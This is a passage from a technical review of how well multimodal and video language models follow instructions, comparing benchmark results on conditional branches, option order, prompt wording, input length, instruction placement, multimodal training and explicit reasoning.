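For a nested instruction, the software builds a tree of conditions and picks one end point as the target. It then puts at least one false condition at a random place in every other path. A wrong path can begin with several true conditions, which will mislead a model that checks only the first. The human check of every item matters here because an edited "fact" can turn out to be true, for example if the cook adds oil later. One printed example has seven branches. In another, with a tree 15 levels deep, Gemini-3-Pro took the wrong path. Few users would write an instruction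 like that, so the deepest trees are best seen as stress tests.

### Scores on selection and nested instructions

These are the TISR scores, in which a reply that follows the wrong branch gets no credit. All the open models in the table are instruct variants.

| Model | Single task, no branches | Selection | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 52.3% | 59.2% | 46.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 49.2% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
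| GPT-5.4 | 34.7% | 16.9% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 43.0% | 25.4% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 36.5% | 18.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.5% | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6% | 12.4% | 5.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 19.1% | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 22.1% | 8.2% | 3.8% |

The eight instruct models of 3 to 9 billion parameters passed between 3.5% and 8.5% of the nested instructions. Much larger models that answer directly did little better, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored slightly above Qwen3.5-397B. The best open model, a thinking variant, reached 28.2%.

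Gemini-3-Pro did better on selection instructions than on single tasks, probably because each branch carries fewer constraints. Its TCSR, which gives partial credit once the branch is right, was 68.5% on selection instructions, only nine points above its TISR. On single tasks the gap was 27 points. Most of its failures on selection instructions therefore came from choosing the wrong branch, not from breaking constraints. Small models also failed mostly by choosing the wrong branch, and they did so more often. Qwen3-VL-8B's TCSR fell from 60.1% on single tasks to 17.8% on selection instructions, so it probably took the right branch less than a third of the time.

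Deeper trees are harder. Gemini-3-Pro carried out the right task in 64.6% of trees with 2 to 4 levels and 55.6% of those with 8 to 14, while the thinking variant of Qwen3.5-397B fell further, from 40.5% to 22.2%. These drops are smaller than one might expect. If Gemini-3-Pro had to judge three conditions in the shallow trees and eleven in the deep ones, with the same chance of error each time, it would have scored about 20% on the deep trees. However, Liu and colleagues sort the trees by their deepest point, and the correct path may be much shorter.

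### Changing the order of the branches

The order in which a user lists the branches should not affect the reply. Xu and colleagues tested this on VCIFBench by swapping Option A and Option B in 26 selection instructions. They report how often each model chose correctly in both orders and how often it did so in at least one. The other columns follow from these two figures. The last two rows show what two simple strategies would produce.

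| Model or strategy | Right in both orders | Right in one order only | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 2 | 5 | 19 |
| Always taking the first option | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Tossing a coin each time | 6 or 7 | 13 | 6 or 7 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and MiniCPM-o-4.5 were wrong in both option orders much more often than in only one. Xu and colleagues interpret the models' low scores as a sign that option order sways them. It does in some cases, but neither a preference for one position nor guessing would make them fail in both orders so often. Consistently misreading the video would produce this pattern. On VCIFBench's reversed clips, for example, a model that reports what usually happens instead of what the clip shows would make the same mistake in either order. A model would also fail in both orders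 if it answered both branches or left the option labels in its reply, and Xu and colleagues saw both faults in the outputs.

Vague instructions in the benchmark may explain a few of the failures. Xu and colleagues found that some selection instructions still had vague conditions after filtering, such as whether the reply should read like a news report or a tutorial. But Gemini-3-Pro was right in both orders on 21 of 26 instructions, which would be very unlikely if many of them were vague.

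With 26 instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B's true rate of being right in both orders could be from about 4% to 35%, and Gemini-3-Pro's from about 61% to 93%. The test is large enough to show that Gemini-3-Pro is more reliable than Qwen3-VL-8B, but not to rank Gemini-3-Pro against GPT-5.4, or Qwen3-VL-8B against MiniCPM-o-4.5.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with more branches, using selection instructions with three conditions and an "else". They moved the true condition from first place to second and third. The table gives the share of replies that carried out the right task, whether or not they met the constraints. The last column is the sum of the three rates.

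| Model | True condition first | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 188% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, thinking | 76.5% | 58.8% | 52.9% | 188% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, instruct | 70.6% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 135% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33.3% | 43.1% | 39.2% | 116% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, instruct | 45.1% | 21.6% | 15.7% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, instruct | 23.5% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 54% |
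| Gemma-4-E4B | 33.3% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 48% |

Liu and colleagues do not say how many instructions they used, but the percentages fit 51. If so, Qwen3.5-9B was right on 23 when the true condition came first and on 8 when it came third. Even on cautious assumptions, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. Gemini-3-Flash's drop from 34 to 28 could easily be chance, and so could Gemma-4-31B's apparent bias against the first position.

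The sums, which Liu and colleagues do not calculate, give a rough test of whether a model uses the conditions at all. If a model ignored the conditions and took the first branch 45% of the time, the second 22% and the third 16%, those would be its pass rates. They could never add up to more than 100%, because the model can choose only one branch each time. The sums for Gemini-3-Flash and both versions of Qwen3.5-397B are far above 100%, so these models must be using the conditions, even though the instruct version of Qwen3.5-397B strongly favours the first branch. Gemma-4-31B's sum is only slightly above 100%, which could be chance. A model that never used the video could produce Qwen3.5-9B's results, but so could one that often misreads the video or fails the task after choosing the right branch.

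### Why a model takes the wrong branch

A model may choose the wrong branch because it misreads the video, favours a position in the list, or never checks the condition. Reordering the branches helps to separate the first two causes. A model that misreads the video should keep choosing the branch with the same condition wherever it appears, while a model that favours first place changes its choice with the order. By this test, position explains many of Qwen3.5-9B's failures on Video-IFBench but fewer than half of Qwen3-VL-8B's on VCIFBench.

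Neither test can show that a model ignores the condition. A model that ignores it might take the first branch by default, but so might a model that checks every condition and cannot determine from the frames which is true. Both would produce the same scores.

Another result from Video-IFBench suggests that misreading is common even among strong models. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of branches. In the easiest version, the model apparently had to choose only between one true condition and the "else", yet Gemini-3-Flash failed a third of the time. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the right task in 37.7% of cases, less often than random guessing would pick the right branch. With four branches, Gemini-3-Flash carried out the right task in 56.5% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 27.5%.

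GPT-5.4's results also suggest that some failures come from missing visual evidence. It chose correctly in both orders on 17 of 26 VCIFBench instructions, so it can follow a conditional instruction about a short clip. Its score of 16.9% on Video-IFBench's selection instructions may be largely due to the sparse frames it received in that benchmark.

A more direct test would ask the model about each condition in a separate yes-or-no question. A model that answers these correctly but then follows the wrong branch of the instruction has identified what the video shows but failed to apply the condition. VCIFBench's pairs of forward and reversed clips could also show whether a model ignores the video, but Xu and colleagues do not report separate scores for these pairs.

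### Changing the wording of a question

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tested whether the wording of a prompt changes a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They wrote 61 versions of the prompt and kept the questions, pictures and videos the same. Some versions only change how the options are labelled, while others add misspellings, promise a reward, threaten a penalty or give the model a role to play. They tested ten models on two sets of picture questions and on MVBench, a set of 4,000 video questions.

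The study measures accuracy, not adherence. A program searches each reply for an option letter, and if it finds none, GPT-4o mini infers which option the model meant. A reply in the wrong form can therefore still count as right. These are the accuracies on video for three sizes of InternVL2.5, an older generation of the InternVL family:

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with the option letter | 60.6% | 68.3% | 70.8% |
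| The same, with options labelled "Option A:" instead of "A." | 64.0% | 70.7% | 73.4% |
| Reply in the form "Answer:" plus the letter | 58.1% | 68.9% | 71.5% |
| The "Answer:" form, with a warning that wrong answers bring a penalty | 37.0% | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| The "Answer:" form, with a warning that wrong formatting brings a penalty | 37.5% | 67.8% | 70.9% |

The penalty warnings lowered the 1B model's accuracy by more than 20 points beyond the effect of the "Answer:" form, but hardly affected the larger models. Compared with the plain request, the warning about wrong answers lowered the 1B model's accuracy by 23.6 points on video but only 6.0 and 3.6 points on the two sets of picture questions. The questions differ between the sets, so video may not be the cause, but the pattern resembles InternVL3.5-2B's collapse on sign-language clips. The accuracy figures don't show whether the 1B model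 gave wrong letters or wrote replies from which no letter could be inferred.

Among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the spread of scores across all the prompts differed by family. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored between 54.8% and 57.5% on video, while MiniCPM-V 2.6 scored between 39.7% and 55.0%.

A score that stays steady when the prompt changes can also mean that the model is ignoring the part that changed. One prompt told the model to act as a careless student who overlooks details and makes frequent mistakes. On 1,500 questions about pictures, GPT-4o dropped from 53.5% to 28.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 51.5% to 20.1%, while InternVL2.5-8B barely changed, from 62.5% to 62.1%. The two proprietary models did what the prompt asked. Ismithdeen and colleagues suggest that open models are steadier partly because their training makes them follow instructions less closely.

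### Passing every version of an instruction

An average over many prompts can hide unreliable behaviour on each one. To measure this, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, had a model write nine close variants of each of IFEval's 541 text-only prompts. Three rephrase the prompt, three add a harmless extra requirement that does not count towards the score, and three change a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". They then counted how often a tested model followed the original and all nine variants.

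GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it followed all ten versions of only 78.4%. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, followed 58.0% of the originals and all ten versions of 22.2%. If the results for each version were independent, with the same success rate as the original prompts, GPT-5 would have passed about 66% of the sets and Qwen3-0.6B fewer than 1%. Failures are therefore concentrated in certain instructions, and even Qwen3-0.6B follows some instructions reliably.

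Instruction-following fell least on the rephrased variants, the only ones that leave the correct behaviour unchanged. GPT-5 followed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for the variants with an extra requirement. The figures for Qwen3-0.6B were 41.4% and 33.3%. Much of the overall drop therefore comes from small changes in what the user wants, not from the wording. In a pilot test with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues found that changing a limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" words could make many replies fail.

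IF-VidCap, VCIFBench and Video-IFBench do not report a comparable score for reworded instructions, so a small model's pass rate on these benchmarks probably overstates how often it would satisfy a request regardless of how a user phrased it.

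## Whether longer video input causes the failures

An instruction to reply with one letter takes up about ten tokens, while a video clip can add thousands of visual tokens to the same prompt. One hypothesis is that this added length makes the model more likely to miss the instruction.

This could happen in two ways. The prompt could outgrow the context window, so that the model has to work at lengths it never saw in training. Or the instruction could fit in the window but have too little influence on the reply. When a model chooses the next token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to e^s, where s is a relevance score that the model computes. If m instruction tokens have the score s and n other tokens have the score r, the instruction's share of the attention is

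m e^s / (m e^s + n e^r).

If ten instruction tokens get the same attention scores as every other token, they receive about 5% of the attention weight in a prompt of 200 tokens, 0.5% in one of 2,000 and 0.1% in one of 10,000. A trained model can compensate by giving the instruction higher scores, and real models compute many sets of attention weights at once. Still, if this dilution causes the failures, instruction-following should keep getting worse as the prompt grows.

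### Prompt length in the sign-language test

Zhao and colleagues report the average number of prompt tokens for each kind of question in CNSL-bench:

| Model | Text | Drawing | Video, 2 frames per second | Video, 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 195 | 415 | 2,102 | 10,659 |
| Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL | 169 | 742 | 1,413 | 6,669 |
| Qwen3-VL | 158 | 590 | 1,163 | 5,445 |
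| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 272 | 2,453 | 8,913 | not tested |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 307 | 2,480 | 1,306 | 3,698 (at most 6 frames per second) |

InternVL3.5-2B almost always gave a letter for text and drawings, but it did so for about 15% of the videos. This share was about the same at both frame rates, even though the higher one made the prompt five times as long. Both prompts were well within the model's 32,000-token training window, and the 8B model never failed on the same videos.

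These figures do not rule out a threshold. The 2B model might follow instructions at 415 visual tokens but fail at anything above 1,500, in which case failures would already have reached their full rate at 2,102. Zhao and colleagues did not run two simple tests that could help settle this. The first would compare a video with a still image of the same length. At two frames per second, a four-second clip gives about eight frames, or 2,048 visual tokens, and a drawing split into seven tiles plus a reduced copy of the whole would take up the same number. If the model still answered with a letter when given the drawing, length alone could not be the cause. The second would cut a video down to a single frame to see whether the model fails even when the video input is short.

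LLaVA-NeXT-7B's results contradict the hypothesis more directly. Its adherence rose from about 5% on text to 71% on video, while its prompts grew from 272 to 8,913 tokens. The extra tokens themselves probably did not help. LLaVA-NeXT-7B used 272 tokens for text questions that took Qwen3-VL only 158, which suggests that its vocabulary covers Chinese poorly. That fits the earlier suggestion that the Chinese descriptions, which only the text questions contain, lowered its adherence.

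Longer video input may slightly reduce adherence in some models. Qwen2-VL-2B's adherence fell from 99.9% to 97.7% between the two frame rates, which is more than chance would produce with 6,707 questions. But GPT-4o-mini always replied with a letter, even with an average of 230,971 prompt tokens per video. That count may reflect how OpenAI charges for images more than how much the model processes.

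### More frames and sharper frames

A cleaner test changes the length of the input for one model and keeps the videos and instructions the same. Xu and colleagues did this on VCIFBench with Qwen3-VL-8B, using seven combinations of resolution and frame rate:

| Longest side, frames per second | Prompt tokens | Instructions passed | Content constraints | All other constraints | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
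| 224 pixels, 0.5 | 1,841 | 29.7% | 56.1% | 81.6% | 234.5 |
| 480 pixels, 0.5 | 3,268 | 29.1% | 57.3% | 80.1% | 218.6 |
| 1080 pixels, 0.25 | 5,845 | 29.4% | 56.6% | 83.0% | 164.0 |
| 720 pixels, 0.5 | 6,463 | 30.1% | 58.7% | 81.3% | 217.4 |
| 1080 pixels, 0.5 | 11,402 | 27.1% | 57.3% | 81.8% | 207.4 |
| 1080 pixels, 1 | 22,519 | 24.8% | 55.7% | 80.4% | 224.8 |
| 1080 pixels, 2 | 37,519 | 26.1% | 54.5% | 81.0% | 268.8 |

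The instruction pass rate stayed between 24.8% and 30.1% as the prompt grew twentyfold. With 306 instructions and a pass rate of about 28%, the standard error is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 306), or 2.6 percentage points, so each rate has a margin of error of about five points. The best setting passed 92 instructions and the worst passed 76, a gap of 5.2 points. If each setting had used different instructions, the margin of error for the difference would be about seven points, so chance alone could explain the gap.

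Because all seven settings used the same instructions, a more sensitive test could count the instructions that passed under only one of the two settings being compared. If fewer than about 65 did, a net difference of 16 would be larger than chance usually produces. Xu and colleagues do not publish that count. Comparing the highest and lowest of seven results also exaggerates the gap.

The four shorter prompts averaged 29.6% and the three longer ones 26.0%, so length may have lowered the score by a few points. The drop does not seem to come from the model forgetting format instructions. At every setting, it satisfied between 80% and 83% of the constraints that were not about content, which cover format, style and structure, with no downward trend. The paper does not report these percentages. They come from subtracting the content results from the overall results, assuming a total of 1,544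 constraints, 431 of them about content, which fits the published percentages. The model's two lowest content scores came with the two longest prompts.

Replies also got longer as the frame rate rose. At 1080 pixels, the average length went from 164 words at 0.25 frames per second to 269 at 2. More frames may have given the model more to describe, which would make it harder to stay within a word limit. A few extremely long replies could also have raised the average.

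The best setting varies by model. MiniCPM-o-4.5 passed the most instructions at 1080 pixels and 0.5 frames per second, and did worse at 1 and 2 frames per second. On IF-VidCap, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B between 8 and 128 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. Its scores generally rose up to 64 frames and dropped at 128. The researchers suggest that the model has trouble with very long sequences.

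Li and colleagues' resolution test casts doubt on prompt length as the reason scores fell at 128 frames. With 32 frames, the scores kept improving as the frames grew from 168 by 168 to 784 by 784 pixels. At the largest size, 32 frames contain about three times as many pixels as the 128 frames at 224 by 224 that lowered the scores. Qwen models use more visual tokens for larger pictures, so the prompt was probably about three times as long too. The model may have more trouble with many separate frames than with many tokens. Li and colleagues show these results only as curves, so it is unclear whether the drop at 128 frames is larger than chance would produce.

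All the videos in both benchmarks last two minutes or less, so the results provide little evidence about long recordings. Neither benchmark includes these tests on InternVL3.5-2B, the model with the most severe failure.

### Where the instruction appears

Models may also follow an instruction less often because of its position in the prompt. The first good evidence came from *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tested three leading models of that year on 71 chats about pictures, each up to 20 turns long. Each chat contained up to six scattered instructions about form, such as starting every sentence with the letter S, and each instruction applied to all later replies. A program checked whether the replies followed the instructions.

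Repeating all the instructions at the end of the input increased the share of instructions the models followed by an average of 22.3 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 47.3% to 73.9%, GPT-4o from 64.7% to 85.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 77.1% to 97.4%. Claude could produce the required form when the instructions were nearby, so most of its failures had come from not applying earlier instructions. But the added list also put the instructions in one place and stated them twice, so position alone does not explain the gain. The models are also old, and ComplexIF, the 2026 benchmark of text conversations, found no detectable effect of conversation length on newer ones.

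*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a question's position by moving the question from after a picture to before it and changing nothing else. In the models tested, each part of the input can draw only on what comes before it. Putting the question first therefore lets it influence how the model processes the picture, but also places it far from the reply. The table shows accuracy on NaturalBench, where a model gets credit for a group of related questions only if it answers all of them correctly.

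| Model | Question before picture | Question after picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Four of the five models did much worse when the question came first. To find out why, Abhinandan and colleagues blocked Qwen3-VL-8B from attending directly to the question as it began its answer. Accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items fell by 5.6 points when the question came after the picture but did not fall when it came before, so the model had not been using that direct connection when the question came first. Blocking attention to the picture instead lowered accuracy by 9.6 points when the question came first and did not lower it when the question came last.

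The number of visual tokens mattered less than their position. The gap between the two orders grew from 5 points with 64 visual tokens to 8 points with 324, then levelled off. Putting two or three copies of the picture after the question did not lower accuracy. Similarly, InternVL3.5-2B's adherence on sign videos was the same at 2,102 and 10,659 tokens. If the letter-only instruction came before the clip, its position could have contributed to the collapse. Repeating the instruction after the clip would be an easy way to test this.

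However, these results measure accuracy on pictures. A model that loses track of a question may still reply in the right format, as LLaVA-1.5 did when it answered "Yes" to everything. Gemma-3-27B is an exception to the effect, but it differs from the other models in both size and design, so either could be the reason.

There is less evidence on video. *Enhancing Temporal Understanding in Video-LLMs through Stacked Temporal Attention in Vision Encoders* (2025) describes tests in which models saw several labelled example clips before the one they had to classify. For most models, it made little difference whether the instruction came at the start, at both ends or inside each example, or was left out. The examples probably made the task clear without the instruction, so this is a weak test of placement. The order within each example mattered more for one model, which scored 37.1% when the clip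 came before its label and 16.0% when the label came first. Google's advice to put text after a video is consistent with this result, and *IV-Bench* (2025), which combines videos with pictures, also puts the text last by default. None of these sources measures how placement affects adherence on video.

### What a model learns and loses in multimodal training

A multimodal model usually starts as a text model that already follows instructions, and the training that adds vision can damage that ability. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training. They used the LLaVA-1.5 design with two text models, Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and trained them on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a widely used set of conversations about pictures. They found that the set contains no explicit instructions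 about output format.

The test used only text. A model had to label movie reviews and other short texts with one of two given labels. Sometimes the labels were meaningless ("foo" and "bar") or reversed, so the correct label for a favourable review was "negative". This distinguishes following the instruction from guessing the usual answer. Extra words in a reply lowered the score.

Both models scored lower after training on LLaVA-Instruct-150K. In one example, the original Llama 2 replied "positive", as instructed, while the trained version gave the same answer in the wrong form, "The sentiment of the movie review is positive".

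Training without pictures also harmed instruction following. Shiono and colleagues also trained the text models on 5,000 written captions with questions and answers, and models whose training data included format instructions scored higher than those whose data did not. Adding 5,000 examples with format instructions to the LLaVA set, about 3% of the total, also raised the scores. A lack of such examples therefore explains the harm better than the presence of pictures does.

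This could explain much of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's failure on the text version of the sign questions. It cannot by itself explain the results for InternVL3.5-2B, which still replied with a letter when given text or drawings. Explaining those results would require a training gap specific to video, such as clips paired mostly with long descriptions. Such training might produce behavior like that of the captioning models on IF-VidCap, which wrote ordinary paragraphs even when users asked for lists or JSON. But those models differ from general models in other ways, and Li and colleagues did not retrain one model on different mixtures of data.

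Training dominated by short answers would have the opposite effect, and could make a model appear to follow instructions better than it does. Qwen2.5-VL-3B replied to every sign video with a letter, although it recognised almost none of the signs. It may have followed the instruction, or it may write a letter whenever a prompt contains four options. Asking for the full text of the chosen option would distinguish the two, but CNSL-bench does not include this test.

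The damage from multimodal training also depends on the original text model. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that the choice of text model mattered more than the choice of training data, and that stronger text models lost more reasoning ability, though commonsense reasoning sometimes improved. The study measured reasoning, so its findings may not apply to instruction following.

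CNSL-bench, VCIFBench and IF-VidCap tested only multimodal models, so their results cannot show how much multimodal training weakened instruction following. The written sign descriptions would allow a direct comparison between LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Mistral-7B, the language model it was built from, because Mistral-7B could be given the same 6,707 text questions. If it also failed to reply with a letter, the problem would predate the visual training.

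### Templates, sampling and software

Software handles video separately from text and pictures, so a fault in the video code could affect video alone. Zhao and colleagues ran most open models with Hugging Face's transformers library and used vLLM to speed up the thinking models. Since the 8B model never failed, a fault would most likely be in the 2B model's own files, such as a wrong chat template, but it would need to have almost no effect on text and drawings.

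In the *IV-Bench* appendix, the prompt for putting the video first wrongly describes the picture as coming first, and the prompt for the other order has the reverse mistake. This may be only a printing error, but if the code used the same text, every model received a false description of its input.

Random sampling could have distorted the 2B model's measured failure. Zhao and colleagues ran InternVL3.5 at a temperature of 1.0, so an adherence rate of 15% means that the model gave a bare letter an average probability of roughly 15%. Always choosing the most likely token would raise adherence sharply if a letter was still the most likely opening for most clips, or lower it towards zero if the start of a sentence was usually more likely. At the same temperature, 97.5% of replies to drawings had the right form, so sampling alone did not cause the collapse. Zhao and colleagues have released their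 data and code, and a 2B model takes little compute to run, so other researchers could repeat the test at a temperature of zero.

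## What explicit reasoning does to adherence

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can list the user's conditions and check a draft against them. But the reasoning also puts hundreds or thousands of tokens between the instruction and the answer. Studies have found both gains and losses in adherence, sometimes for the same model.

### Losses in text-only models

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 15 language models on two text benchmarks. (This is a different group from the one behind IF-VidCap.) One benchmark was IFEval. The other, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions that combine several constraints, some of them with branches. For most of the models, they compared ordinary replies with replies to a prompt that asked the model to think step by step about the constraints and then answer. These are the shares of constraints that some of the models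 satisfied:

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 36.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
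| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |

Every model except Mixtral did worse on IFEval when it reasoned, and the median loss was about six points. Every model did worse on ComplexBench. The losses were smaller in the two comparisons where developers had trained the model to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on ComplexBench with its thinking mode on. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from DeepSeek-V3, scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3 on IFEval and 0.1 below it on ComplexBench.

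Li, Yu and colleagues also read the replies to see what reasoning had changed. It often helped with valid JSON and with rules that go against ordinary writing habits. One user wanted a cover letter to end with a phone number and nothing after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put a full stop after the number when it answered directly, but left it off after reasoning about the rule. In other cases, the model planned the content carefully but exceeded a word limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as a translation in a reply meant to be in one language.

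At least one of the failures printed in the paper is a scoring error. The user asked for a haiku in Italian without commas. The haiku had no commas, but the reasoning before it did, so the reply was marked as a failure. According to the paper, only the answer is scored, so this case may be an exception. If the program often scored the reasoning too, the true losses are smaller than the table shows.

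### Attention to the constraints

To explain the losses, Li, Yu and colleagues measured how much attention a model gives to the words of the constraints while it writes its answer. GPT-4o first marked those words in the prompt. For each layer of the model, they then calculated

β = (1/|A|) Σ_t (1/|C|) Σ_j a_tj,

where A is the set of tokens in the answer, C is the set of constraint tokens in the prompt, and a_tj is the attention that answer token t gives to constraint token j. The attention drop is β for the direct answer minus β for the answer after reasoning. It was positive in most cases, and on average it was larger when reasoning had made the reply worse.

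A positive drop in attention to the constraints is weak evidence of a problem. Reasoning adds text that takes up some of the model's attention, as a long video would, so each word of the prompt gets a smaller share even if the model treats the constraints as no less relevant than anything else. The measure also misses attention to copies of the constraints in the model's reasoning. The difference between replies that reasoning helped and those it harmed is more informative, but Li, Yu and colleagues plot it only for two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and it does not show that low attention caused the failures.

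If dilution were the main cause, longer reasoning should do more harm. Li, Yu and colleagues found almost no relation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on the score, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.15 across models and benchmarks. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), a study of mathematics problems with added constraints, did find that longer reasoning impaired instruction following. It varied the length deliberately, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation. But its finding may not apply here, because reasoning about mathematics is mostly about the problem, whereas Li, Yu and colleagues told their models to think about the constraints.

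### The same model with thinking on and off

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) switched the thinking mode of Qwen3 text models on and off while keeping the parameters and IFEval prompts the same. This avoided the change in prompt that comes with asking a model to reason, and the difference in training that comes with comparing two variants. The scoring program checked only the final answer, so commas in the reasoning could not count as violations.

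Thinking lowered the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied by 0.6 to 3.5 points, depending on model size. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B satisfied every constraint on about 28 of the 541 prompts that it had failed with thinking off, but failed about 35 that it had passed. The net loss could easily be chance, but the two modes gave different results on more than a tenth of the prompts.

Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints by how thinking affected Qwen3's adherence to them. Adherence rose 5.3 points overall on the first group, which mostly requires a model to count or to coordinate parts of the reply. It fell 8.5 points on the second, which requires an exact local form, such as avoiding commas. This split is weak evidence because Senthil Kumar chose the groups from the same results. Tencent's Hunyuan family is a better test. With the same groups, all four Hunyuan models improved on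 the first, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and got worse on the second, by 5.3 to 9.6. Three of them did slightly better overall with thinking on, and the fourth was unchanged.

Much of the loss on exact forms comes from longer answers, which give a model more chances to include a forbidden comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar word counts, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This comparison left out at least 42% of the pairs, including those in which thinking had changed the length most, so it may understate the remaining loss.

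Models often discussed a constraint in their reasoning and then failed to follow it, so forgetting the constraint does not seem to be the main problem. Senthil Kumar used a model trained for web search to score how closely passages of the reasoning matched each constraint. The average match was highest for replies that reasoning had caused to fail. For constraints on counting and coordination, a close match hardly predicted success.

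### One letter in reply to a video

The sign-language questions in CNSL-bench ask for the simplest possible form, and some models follow it slightly less often when they think first. Zhao and colleagues report 100% adherence on every kind of input for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off and for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. With thinking, the results were:

| | Text | Drawing | Video, 2 frames per second | Video, 10 frames per second |
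|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, adherence | 99.8% | 96.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning tokens | 1,006 | 1,447 | 845 | 843 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, adherence | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning tokens | 2,046 | 285 | 407 | 267 |

Zhao and colleagues describe Qwen3-VL-8B's decline as slight but consistent. In the overall figures, however, it appears only on text, where it amounts to about 60 of 6,707 replies. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always replied in the required form, even though both reasoned first.

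Zhao and colleagues suggest that wordy reasoning and "drifting constraints" caused the declines, but they did not test either explanation. Qwen3-VL-8B's results fit the first, because its reasoning about text was at least five times as long as its reasoning about pictures or video. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worst on the input it reasoned about longest, but it reasoned longer about text than about video and failed less often on text. The failures could also have come from replies that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Since Zhao and colleagues extracted thinking models' answers by hand, it is unclear what they counted as a failure of form.

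Thinking improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by more than enough to offset its loss of adherence. On drawings, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 51.6%. The 51.6% may exclude malformed replies, but counting them all as wrong would lower it only to about 50%.

CNSL-bench does not include a thinking run of InternVL3.5-2B, which gave a letter for only 15% of the videos. Reasoning might have helped the model by restating the instruction after the video, or it might have produced even more text without a letter.

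### Gains on instructions with many constraints

Thinking looks much more useful on Video-IFBench. Liu and colleagues tested instruct and thinking variants of 13 models. These are some of their overall TISR scores:

| Model | Instruct | Thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.6% | 32.2% | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.2% | 37.5% | +12.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 30.4% | 46.1% | +15.7 |
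| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 18.0% | 26.2% | +8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 18.6% | 22.0% | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 25.8% | 33.5% | +7.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 16.0% | 16.5% | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 16.6% | 18.1% | +1.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 20.8% | 19.1% | −1.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 22.7% | 22.3% | −0.4 |

With thinking turned on, Qwen3.5-9B scored 1.8 points higher than the instruct version of Qwen3.5-397B, which has more than 40 times as many parameters. This lead is within the margin of error, but it was the same when a smaller judge scored the replies. In this family, turning on thinking made more difference than any increase in model size that Liu and colleagues tested.

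The model improved most, proportionally, on instructions that required it to choose a branch. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 12.4% to 32.0% on selection instructions and from 5.0% to 11.9% on nested instructions. But choosing the right branch more often cannot explain the whole gain, because the model's score on single tasks without branches also rose, from 22.6% to 35.9%.

IF-VidCap includes four models with thinking on and off. All of them passed more instructions with it on:

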